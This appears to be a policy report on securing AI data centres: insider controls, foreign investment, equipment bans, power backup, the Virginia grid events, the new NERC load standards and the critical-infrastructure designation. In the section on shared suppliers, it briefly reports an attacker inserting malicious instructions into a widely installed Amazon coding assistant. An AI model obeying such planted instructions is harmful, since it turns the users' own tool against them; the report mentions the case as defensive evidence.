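- In Britain, employers filling most jobs may ask only about "unspent" convictions, meaning those that the law does not yet disregard. National security vetting needs an official sponsor.
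- In the European Union, data protection law lets an employer handle criminal records only under official control or where legislation specifically allows it.
- In the United States, an employer needs written consent before it buys a background report. It generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees for lacking citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors. A security clearance needs a government sponsor and a job that involves classified information.

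These limits protect people from arbitrary exclusion and should be kept. Many leading AI researchers were born outside the country they work in, so a company that treated foreign birth as a warning sign would lose much of its talent. It would also overlook citizens who pose a risk because they need money.

A spy with a clean record will pass a background check, and someone with a stolen identity may too. In one American prosecution, a woman in Arizona had helped North Korean workers use the identities of real Americans to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. Construction is another problem, since thousands of people from many subcontractors may work on a large site before it has locks.

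Least privilege limits what a malicious employee can do. Each person gets only the access their job requires, and loses it when the job ends. A cooling engineer can enter the pump room but not the data hall, and a researcher can query a model but not copy its weights. NPSA warns that an attacker who takes over an administrator's account or computer gains the administrator's access, and may be able to erase evidence of the attack. Operators should therefore keep logs on a separate system that the administrator cannot change.

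A two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive action, such as removing a storage drive or adding a program to the approved list. If one employee in a thousand were corrupt and the company paired employees at random, both members of a pair would be corrupt about once in a million times. But real pairs aren't random, because a corrupt manager can choose a junior partner who won't object. A tired colleague may also approve a request without reading it. The second person needs enough knowledge to understand the action and enough independence to refuse.

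The rule is also expensive. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so a site that always needs two technicians in the hall needs about ten. Companies should probably reserve the rule for the few actions that could expose the weights or shut down the site. For everything else, narrow permissions and good records cost less and annoy staff less, which matters because people find ways around rules that stop them from working.

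### Foreign investors and access to data

A hostile state could try to gain access to a data centre through investment. The main American safeguard is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. It can examine deals that give a foreign buyer control of an American business, and smaller stakes in some sensitive businesses if they bring a board seat, access to technical information or a say in important decisions. CFIUS normally has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide. Most deals that raise concerns end with conditions, such as keeping the investor away from certain systems, but the President can block or reverse a deal.

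CFIUS can also review some purchases and leases of land because the land is near listed military sites or in certain ports. WilmerHale advises developers to check for this before they choose a site, and to check separately whether a data centre's functions, such as hosting the landing point of an undersea cable, make foreign investment in it reviewable.

In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency company with Chinese owners, to sell land within a mile of an American nuclear missile base in Wyoming and to remove its computers. The company had bought the land two years earlier without notifying CFIUS, which learned of the deal from a member of the public. Notification is voluntary for most deals, so the system partly depends on somebody noticing unreported ones. CFIUS has also traditionally had little power over a foreign company that starts a new business from scratch, unless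 the land involved gives it authority over the project.

A foreign state might also get access through a contract. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give "countries of concern" access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, or to certain data about the government. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The programme bans some transactions, including the sale of such data, and allows many supplier, employment and investment agreements only if the company follows set security requirements. For example, an operator that hires a Chinese-owned maintenance firm would have to check whether the firm's engineers could access this data.

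The programme protects personal and government data, which does not normally include model weights. A developer could therefore comply fully and still leave the weights, its most valuable file, exposed to the same maintenance firm. Export controls and the developer's own contracts have to protect them instead.

### Equipment from adversary countries

Several American rules restrict equipment and software because of who made it. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation law bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. It also generally stops agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment in important roles, so it affects any large cloud provider that wants government business. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology transactions with companies controlled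 by foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Federal Communications Commission refuses to approve new communications equipment from companies on a security list. Congress is still arguing over components for data centres on military land. Britain also has powers over risky vendors.

A list of banned companies is easy to apply to a camera labelled with its maker's name, but less helpful for a pump controller whose American manufacturer bought a circuit board from a subcontractor. WilmerHale, which sells advice on these matters, recommends that developers find out where equipment, firmware and software were designed, made, programmed and updated, where the servicing takes place, and who ultimately owns each vendor. These are the right questions. The one about updates is especially important, because a hostile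 company in charge of a harmless controller's updates can make it dangerous years later.

The strongest argument for such rules is that state-backed hackers are already entering critical infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt them in a crisis, according to American warnings cited by WilmerHale. But China's Volt Typhoon, the best-known of these groups, often got in through flaws in network equipment from American companies and then used stolen passwords. A ban on Chinese equipment would not have kept the group out, and prompt updates and tighter control of passwords would have done more.

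A part's country of origin still matters where a supplier could hide something that no buyer would find, or could refuse to provide parts and repairs during a conflict. But replacing every foreign part would be slow and costly, and some parts have no ready substitute. It would be better to start with equipment that can receive software updates or communicate outside the site, such as battery controllers, cameras and the small processors that manage servers. This equipment could leak data or accept commands, which a steel pipe can't do.

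## Power supply and the electricity grid

Power resilience means that data centres can keep running when the grid fails, and that their response to grid faults doesn't destabilise the grid. If thousands of backup batteries and generators take over at the same moment, the sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid.

### Surviving a grid failure

Engineers use N for the number of units a site needs to carry its full load. A site with N+1 has one spare unit, and a site with 2N has two complete sets, each able to carry the full load. For example, a site that draws 100 MW, cooling included, needs 34 diesel generators of 3 MW each. N+1 would mean 35 generators and 2N would mean 68.

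One spare generator protects a large site less than it seems to. If each generator has an assumed 1% chance of failing to start, a site that needs 34 generators has a 29% chance of falling short with no spare, 5% with one spare and 0.6% with two. Large sites can reduce this risk by dividing their load into blocks, each with its own generators and its own spare. A 2N design also supplies each rack by two separate routes, so a fire in one switchboard does not stop the servers.

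Operators express the result as availability, the share of the year in which the power is on. The yearly outage is (1 − availability) × 8,760 hours. Tier III's 1.6 hours correspond to an availability of 99.982%, and Tier IV's 26 minutes to 99.995%. These are long-run averages, so a site could run for nine years without an outage, lose power for 16 hours in the tenth, and still meet the Tier III figure.

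Such figures also depend on how independent the spare equipment is. Two power lines that each work 99.9% of the time would both be out at the same time for about 32 seconds a year if their faults were unrelated. If a tenth of the faults affected both lines, for instance because they shared a substation, this overlap would be about 53 minutes a year.

Sites use batteries for minutes and fuel for hours because of the amount of energy they need. Running the 100 MW site on batteries for five minutes takes 100 MW × 5/60 hours, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh). Generators usually start within seconds, so most of this is a margin for a failed start and a second attempt. Running the site on diesel for a day takes 2,400 MWh. A generator produces about 3.7 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so the site would burn roughly 650,000 litres, enough to fill 18 road tankers of 36,000 litres each.

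Running a 1.2 GW site, the size of Stargate Abilene, on diesel for a day would take almost 8 million litres of fuel and more than 200 tankers, possibly during a storm that had closed the roads. Diesel can power an ordinary data centre through a long outage, but it is hardly practical for the largest AI sites.

### How much backup a training site needs

A developer that only trains models can do without most of this equipment. At Abilene's capital cost, leaving 100 MW of chips idle wastes about $2 million a day. Diesel generators cost very roughly $1 million per megawatt, so full backup would cost about $100 million. To pay for themselves, the generators would have to prevent around 48 days of outages over the chips' assumed five-year life. A grid connection that works 99.9% of the time would be out for less than two days in that period.

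This calculation leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which a developer in a close race may consider far greater than the cost of idle chips. It also leaves out the number of interruptions. Ten short outages do more harm than one outage of the same total length, because each outage loses the work done since the last checkpoint and requires a restart.

A training site therefore needs minutes of battery power more than days of fuel. The batteries keep it running through brief dips in supply. In a longer outage, they let it save a checkpoint and keep the coolant moving while the chips cool.

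### The Virginia event of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that diverts electrical surges to earth) failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, and its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs what followed.

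Automatic switches disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as they should. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so the switches then reconnect the line to test whether the fault has gone. They did this three times from each end, but the fault was still there each time. The voltage supplied to nearby customers dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
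|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnect at once |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | Second attempt, end A |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Second attempt, end B |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | Third attempt, end A |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Third attempt, end B |

Around 1,500 MW of demand left the grid during these 82 seconds, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own controls moved the load to backup power, and the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them.

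How long each data centre stayed off the grid depended on its uninterruptible power supply (UPS). An ordinary battery UPS takes over during a voltage dip and returns the load to the grid moments after the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

Most of the lasting loss of demand came from a setting that counts voltage dips. Typically, if the controls detect three dips within a minute, they move the site to backup power and keep it there until somebody reconnects it. The setting is presumably a precaution, since repeated dips may mean that the supply is about to fail. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand immediately left the grid and stayed off it for hours. The line's switches and the data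 centres' controls each worked as designed, but nobody had coordinated them.

When demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce more power than customers are using and spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency. The frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, so operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. Neither change endangered the grid, but NERC was concerned that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station and not for the sudden loss of so many customers.

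NERC advised grid companies to obtain computer models of how large sites react to faults, to study how much demand one fault could remove, and to take data centres into account when setting automatic reconnection. It also recommended limits on how fast sites may return to the grid, because 1,500 MW of demand returning at once would also disturb it.

Virginia had another sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of demand in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, the 2026 event began when a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes,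 and NERC allows 30.

The second wave is the most worrying part of the 2026 event, because one group of data centres set off another. Removing the dip counters would probably not be enough, since the second group was reacting to high voltage.

### Power swings from training

Training an AI model can disturb the grid even when all equipment is working normally. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, and they draw much less power during the pause. Saving a checkpoint can have the same effect. Meta reported that training Llama 3 caused swings in power demand of tens of megawatts.

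Suppose a site alternates between one second at 100 MW and one second at 60 MW. To keep its demand on the grid at the average of 80 MW, it would have to charge a store at 20 MW for one second and discharge it at the same rate during the next. The store would need to hold only 5.6 kilowatt-hours, less than a thousandth of the five-minute battery's capacity. But it would have to fill and empty 43,200 times a day, which would quickly wear out many ordinary batteries. Capacitors are better suited to this because they tolerate far more cycles, although they hold less energy.

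The timing of swings in demand matters as well as their size. Distant groups of generators on a large grid naturally oscillate against each other, typically once every one to ten seconds. A load that rises and falls at the same rate can amplify these oscillations. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes significant oscillations that developed within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond, though it does not attribute them specifically to AI training.

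Developers can also use software to reduce the swings, by limiting how quickly the chips change their power draw or by giving them pointless calculations to do during the pauses. These calculations need no new equipment, but they would raise this site's electricity use by a quarter if they kept demand at 100 MW throughout. Energy storage in or near the racks costs more at first but wastes much less electricity.

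### American rules for large loads

No federal reliability standard applied to data centres at the time of the 2024 event, so NERC began by sending alerts to the companies that run the grid. It issued the first in September 2025 and found from the replies that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. A stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026), listed seven "essential actions", including collecting each site's UPS settings, installing fault recorders and, where possible, testing new sites at 10% above and below normal voltage. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

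The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can make NERC's standards mandatory, decided this was too slow. Its order of 16 July, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gave NERC until 31 December to file standards for computing loads. The largest Virginia event occurred six days after the order.

Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises the three draft standards as they stood in August:

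- CLO-001 covers connection studies. Grid planners set out the data that each site has to report, including how it behaves during faults and what its computers will do, with updates due at least every 13 months.
- CLO-002 requires sites to share operating data, maintain a line of communication with the grid's control room, and follow its instructions.
- CLO-003 requires recorders that capture what happens during a fault, and a process for setting the site's protective equipment.

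Information about what a data centre's computers will do may also be useful beyond the grid. In its May alert, NERC asked grid planners to find out whether a site would train AI models, serve them or mine cryptocurrency. Few other public rules require anyone to collect this information.

The drafts apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's earlier proposal would have applied from 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller operators much work, but 40 separate sites of 40 MW with identical settings could cause another event like the one in 2024 without any of them falling under the standards.

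The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposals do not set minimum requirements for ride-through, which means staying connected to the grid during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. Such requirements would be the most direct way to prevent another Virginia event, but NERC does not expect to address them until 2027.

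Some regions have moved faster. Texas has had a ride-through rule for large loads since 1 August 2026. PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own rules to keep data centres connected during faults (PJM, 2026). MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, has proposed reliability requirements with a separate category for large sites with at least 25 MW of computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

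POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the Amazon engineer Shalin Savalia, argues that data centres should agree to ride through grid disturbances and help write the settings. Savalia admits that disturbances would then reach further into the building, that some UPS firmware was never meant for such adjustments, and that some existing equipment cannot ride through them. But planners who lack reliable data tend to assume the worst. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells them to assume that a doubtful site will disconnect whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, a condition that every dip in the 2024 event would have met.

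In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) writes that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open, and takes this as proof that firm rules protect the grid without slowing development. Cooper runs ON.energy, a power equipment supplier that stands to gain from such rules. The new sites show that developers can build to the standard, but only a real fault will show whether the sites stay connected.

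FERC, meanwhile, is trying to connect data centres faster. On 18 June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large loads, including rules for sites with their own power stations and for customers willing to reduce their demand. Five had filed reforms by mid-November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed studying new loads and new power stations together in a one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand or on customers who bring their own generating capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

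Faster connection makes the delay in setting ride-through requirements more serious. David Souder, who oversees PJM's system operations, said the requirements need to be in place before a site connects. Every site that opens before they are set may later need new settings or equipment, or an exemption.

### Texas law on emergency cuts

Texas also has a law for power shortages, Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. It applies mainly to sites that request 75 MW or more, though the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, which should discourage speculative applications.

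Sites that connect after the end of 2025 also need equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. The law does not require developers to buy backup generators, but they must disclose any that can supply at least half of their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used most of its other options, it can have the utility order sites with these generators to run them or reduce demand.

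Emergency cuts, which take a site off the grid, are compatible with ride-through, which keeps it connected. Grid operators can manage a cut they ordered and plan for the site's return, but in Virginia they found out about the lost load only after it had disconnected.

### Ireland and Britain

Ireland requires more of new data centres than Texas does. Data centres used about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2024, and new connections around Dublin had almost stopped. Under the connection policy of December 2025, a new site must provide generation or storage that matches the full capacity it requests and takes part in the electricity market. After a six-year transition period, the site must also match 80% of its yearly consumption with additional renewable power from Ireland.

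The Irish generators mainly protect the national supply. They may be near the data centre instead of on its site, and a generator connected through a public power line cannot supply the data centre if that line fails. Generators on site, with controls that let them run separately from the grid, could protect both the national supply and the data centre.

Britain has relied on incentives. According to Clark, the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, which can support data centres of more than 500 MW and offer faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. The planned discounts include up to £16 per MWh in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, although Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027* notes that how to allocate them was still under consultation. At £16 per MWh, a 500 MW site running at full power all year would save about £70 million. The discounts reward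 a site for its location, which helps the grid if there is spare power nearby, but qualifying for one does not show that the site can cope with a fault.

Grid connections are valuable because the queue is so long. *Pipe dream* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) cites figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, showing that customers were waiting for 125 GW in July 2026, about 73 GW of it for data centres. Peak demand in Great Britain the previous winter was 45 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, but the country's grid is much smaller than the one that absorbed the Virginia events, and a sudden loss of 3,800 MW would be more than 8% of its winter peak.

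HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 2026) offers help with connections to "strategic" projects that pass five tests. The energy test asks developers to make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request, support security of supply, and contribute to a flexible and resilient system. Strategic sites should also report each year on their energy use and their participation in flexibility services. These aims are reasonable, but the test does not specify how long a site should ride through a fault or how much demand it should be able to cut.

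A campaigner quoted in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the covenant's effect on the climate. The government could still put firm numbers into individual connection agreements, where they would bind the developer.

### Whether on-site power stations help

The covenant lets "exceptionally strategic" sites run their own generators while they wait for a grid connection. The main benefit here is speed, though developers often present on-site power as a gain in resilience. Its effect on reliability depends on whether the power station adds to the grid supply or replaces it.

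A data centre with both a grid connection and its own gas turbines can survive the loss of either if the turbines can start and run without the grid. Abilene will probably end up with both. A data centre that depends entirely on its own turbines needs many spares. Suppose it needs 100 MW from 20 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, and that their failures are unrelated.

| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Hours a year with less than 100 MW |
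|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 MW | 1,982 |
| 6 | 120 MW | 287 |
| 7 | 140 MW | 33 |
| 8 | 160 MW | 3.3 |

Even with 60% more capacity than it needs, the site would fall short of the Tier III figure. Batteries and slowing down some of the work would help, but any price comparison between on-site and grid electricity should include the cost of the spare turbines.

The turbines also share a fuel supply. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026), a law firm, describes a British strategy in which the developer connects to the gas network to generate electricity on site. The site then depends on the gas network instead of the electricity grid, and the two can fail together. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, cold weather shut down gas wells and power stations, and power cuts then stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to the power stations. Diesel or liquefied gas stored on site avoids this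 problem until it runs out.

A data centre with no grid connection cannot disturb the grid, which is an advantage for other electricity users. In March 2026, Pure Data Centre Group opened what Linklaters calls Europe's first islanded data centre microgrid, a self-contained power system, outside Dublin. However, the generators at such a site cannot supply the public during a shortage, which is the main benefit Ireland's policy is meant to secure.

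A data centre that relied on a single large nuclear reactor would need another full power supply, because such reactors usually stop for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel and sometimes shut down without warning. Some nuclear deals also provide little backup. Linklaters cites Microsoft's 20-year agreement to support the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island. That power will travel over the public grid, so it will help to prevent regional shortages but will not keep a Microsoft data centre running if the local substation fails. Several small reactors on one site could provide a more reliable supply, if developers can build them at a reasonable price.

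### Flexible demand and guaranteed uptime

Data centres could also reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. Planners usually treat them as constant loads, but Ofgem is setting up a taskforce on making them more flexible, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so a site that can use less power during those hours may be able to connect before new lines and power stations are ready.

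If a grid operator asked a 100 MW training site to halve its demand for 40 hours a year, the site would lose the equivalent of 20 hours' work, or about 0.2% of the year. Connecting even a month earlier seems worth that loss. A site of the same size that serves models and promises 99.982% availability can be down for only 1.6 hours a year, so it could not simply switch off half its servers for 40 hours. It could send requests to another site with spare chips or run its generators, but the generators would burn about 540,000 litres of diesel over the year, which local air pollution rules may not allow.

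Savalia points out that flexibility and ride-through use the same equipment and settings, and that grid operators are unlikely to trust promises of flexibility from an industry that disconnects gigawatts of demand without warning. An agreement to cut demand should therefore include ride-through, limits on how fast the site may reduce and restore its demand, and regular testing. The remote commands for these cuts also need protection from intruders.

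British policy on flexibility is inconsistent. The covenant encourages it, but CMS's *Powering the Future* notes that critical national infrastructure sites, which now include data centres, are exempt from the planned power cuts that grid operators use in an emergency. Texas law does nearly the opposite, ensuring that large new sites can be cut off. The exemption makes sense for a data centre that a hospital depends on, but it makes much less sense to protect a training run while homes lose power, since the run can resume from a checkpoint the next day.

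## What critical infrastructure means and whether AI data centres qualify

British data centres are exempt from planned power cuts because the government has labelled them critical national infrastructure. Governments give this label to assets and services whose loss they judge would seriously harm the country. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congress first used this wording in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and many later laws repeat it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. Britain's official definition is a little wider because it refers to "loss or compromise".

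The critical infrastructure label can help officials decide whom to help first in a crisis, and it can give the government and companies a channel for sharing information about threats. It can also bring duties, such as reporting attacks, but usually only if a separate law imposes them.

### The British designation of September 2024

Data centres joined 13 existing sectors, including energy, water and health, in Britain's critical national infrastructure. The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'* reports that the government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and help coordinating the emergency services. If someone attacked a data centre holding NHS patients' records, for example, the government would step in to limit the effect on appointments and operations.

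The designation added no duties, and industry representatives described it as a statement of intent. Its clearest benefit was to exempt data centres from power cuts. In autumn 2022, when Britain was preparing for possible gas shortages, the plans for rolling blackouts spared telecommunications companies but not the data centres that some of them depended on. The claim that the designation would deter cyber criminals was less convincing. The government did not explain how it would do so when The Record asked, and criminals who want a ransom may even prefer a victim that provides essential services.

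The critical infrastructure designation covers the whole data centre sector, so a data centre that only trains AI models has the same status as one that stores hospital records. Some sites that handle government or defence data already had their own designations.

### The American system of sectors

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency that deals with its companies. The Department of Energy leads for energy and the Treasury for finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads for eight sectors and coordinates the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has told other agencies not to follow these assignments too strictly. He would prefer that the agency with the best relationship with a company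 take the lead.

Data centres have no US critical infrastructure sector of their own. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, points out that they fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. A large cloud provider normally counts as part of the information technology sector, which CISA leads. But the Treasury has an interest in a data centre that processes payments, and the Department of Energy has an interest in a power station built beside it. The think tank wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector.

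Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector does not by itself oblige a company to do much. In April 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum, NSM-22, that gave more weight to minimum requirements. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* acknowledges "the limits of a voluntary approach". However, a memorandum cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not granted. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency, the lead federal agency for the water sector, told states to check the cyber security of water systems during routine inspections. Three states sued, a court suspended the instruction, and the agency withdrew it.

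Responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure may also shift from the federal government to the states. Humphreys (2026) writes in *Critical Infrastructure* that Congress could restore a national framework or let the main responsibilities pass to the states. State-level protection would suit a local water company better than an AI service with users in all 50 states.

### The case for an AI sector

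The fullest argument for designation comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) proposes a sector that would include model developers, AI data centres, chip designers and factories, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Its argument depends on four premises:

1. Essential services depend on AI.
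2. A failure in AI would spread to many of them.
3. These services have no adequate substitute.
4. Designation would bring protection that the market does not provide.

ARI supports the first premise mainly with examples of AI use. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to help review drug applications, customs officers use it to analyse border crossings, and 64% of federal employees in a 2024 survey used AI applications daily or several times a week. But an agency can use AI without depending on it. If the drug reviewers lost their AI tools for a day, they would work more slowly and the agency would carry on. Some of ARI's other examples, such as fraud detection at banks, involve older kinds of machine learning that often run on ordinary servers.

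In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a stronger argument about future dependence. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, transport and communications, and expect it to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; those utilities have struggled with cyber-attacks ever since. The comparison is a good reason to prepare early, but it does not identify which data centres are critical.

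On the second premise, ARI is right that shared suppliers can spread a failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, though no data centre had failed. ARI gives an AI example from July 2025, when an attacker put malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

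Both examples involve bad software rather than the loss of a building, so they support securing models and updates more than guarding data centres. A model that runs on its developer's servers is easier to repair than millions of separate computers, because the developer can restore the old version for everyone at once. Nobody seems to know how far an AI outage would spread. Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk centre, writes in *From Code to Concrete* that the possible consequences of failures in digital infrastructure are "not well understood".

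Whether substitutes exist depends on how long the outage lasts and how much spare capacity is available. Several companies sell capable models, and a customer who has prepared can switch between them quickly. But if a supplier with 30% of the market failed, the others would need to serve 43% more demand, and the American Security Project says demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. Some users would have to wait, and without a priority list, a hospital could wait behind users generating videos. For many tasks the real substitute is still a person, so the Carnegie paper's warning about lost staff matters. The third premise is probably false for most services today, but it could become true without a deliberate decision.

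The fourth premise is the weakest at present. ARI argues that developers have commercial reasons to protect their own property but that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". A lead agency could look at the risks shared by several companies, pass on intelligence and develop common standards. That is plausible, but the government's capacity to do these things has shrunk:

- CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. By September 2026 it had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that it has also cut back its help to infrastructure operators.
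- CISA wants to recruit generalists in place of advisers who specialise in one sector (Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*), so a new AI sector might not get an AI specialist.
- The department dismantled the main forum for confidential talks with industry in 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026 without the old forum's liability protections, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains. Companies may hesitate to describe a break-in to officials and competitors if a regulator or a court could use what they say.

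Designation would also do less for incident reporting than ARI implies. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA completes the detailed rule, which it was still finalising in September 2026, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). The 2024 draft already covered most companies above small-business size in the existing 16 sectors, which would include the large cloud providers.

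### The case against a new sector

The US government has refused similar requests before. CISA uses four tests for a new sector: its members must perform a common function, disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and designation must offer a real benefit. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to add space as a sector, because space systems were already part of many other sectors. It also declined to add the bioeconomy, because its risks were not distinctive enough.

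ARI answers that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. These points distinguish AI developers from the bioeconomy, but they do little to distinguish data centres, whose main physical risks are fire, power cuts and attack. The objection to a space sector also seems to apply to AI, because if every sector uses AI, as ARI expects, AI will be spread across the other sectors much as space systems are.

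In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, acting director Andersen describes AI as a capability that comes from infrastructure, and says the things that make it work, including data centres and communications, are "probably critical". This view fits a power cut or a bombing better than it fits a corrupted model, which could give dangerous answers while every building was working normally.

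Another objection is that a new sector would duplicate the work of existing agencies. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over who led it. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's report, favours CISA because it already works across departments. But the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more influence over AI policy under President Trump, and CISA is not on the White House's AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Hayden also said that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. That could bring in an AI developer without a new sector or a dispute over who leads it.

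The regulatory burden of designating AI data centres as critical infrastructure depends on which duties come with the designation. A cloud provider may already report to federal customers, state regulators, banks and grid operators, each with its own forms. Completing these forms is a fixed cost, which is harder on small companies because they have fewer customers to spread it over. Creating a new sector would reduce the burden if its lead agency persuaded the other bodies to accept one common report. Otherwise, it would add another report to the existing ones.

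Designation could also create moral hazard: companies may take less care if they expect someone else to bear the cost. A data centre that is exempt from planned power cuts has a little less reason to buy generators or learn to reduce its demand. This effect is probably small, since the exemption does not protect against fires or broken cables. Free government help after a cyber-attack might have a larger effect. Governments can limit the problem by reserving priority help for companies that meet a security standard.

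The label might also protect favoured firms from competition. ARI wants the government to identify "systemically important" AI companies, and the lead agency to coordinate financing, emergency supply powers and faster permits. A company on that list would gain advantages over its smaller rivals. ARI itself worries that too many services rely on a handful of developers, and this help could make those developers more dominant. In Britain, the government announced the 2024 designation alongside a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, and presented the label partly as reassurance for investors. Governments would reduce the risk by publishing the criteria for support and not giving it to companies merely because they are large.

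On balance, the evidence does not yet justify a separate American critical infrastructure sector covering everything from chip factories to chatbots. The case is better for giving priority to particular data centres and models whose failure would stop an essential service, which CISA could do within the existing sectors. Kolasky expects both AI developers and data centre operators to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, but told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

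### Protecting an asset and protecting a function

An asset is a particular thing, such as a data centre, while a function is something people need done, such as treating patients or paying wages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* uses CISA's list of 55 national critical functions as a starting point for its work on public safety. Andersen plans to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, and so would choose assets according to the functions they support.

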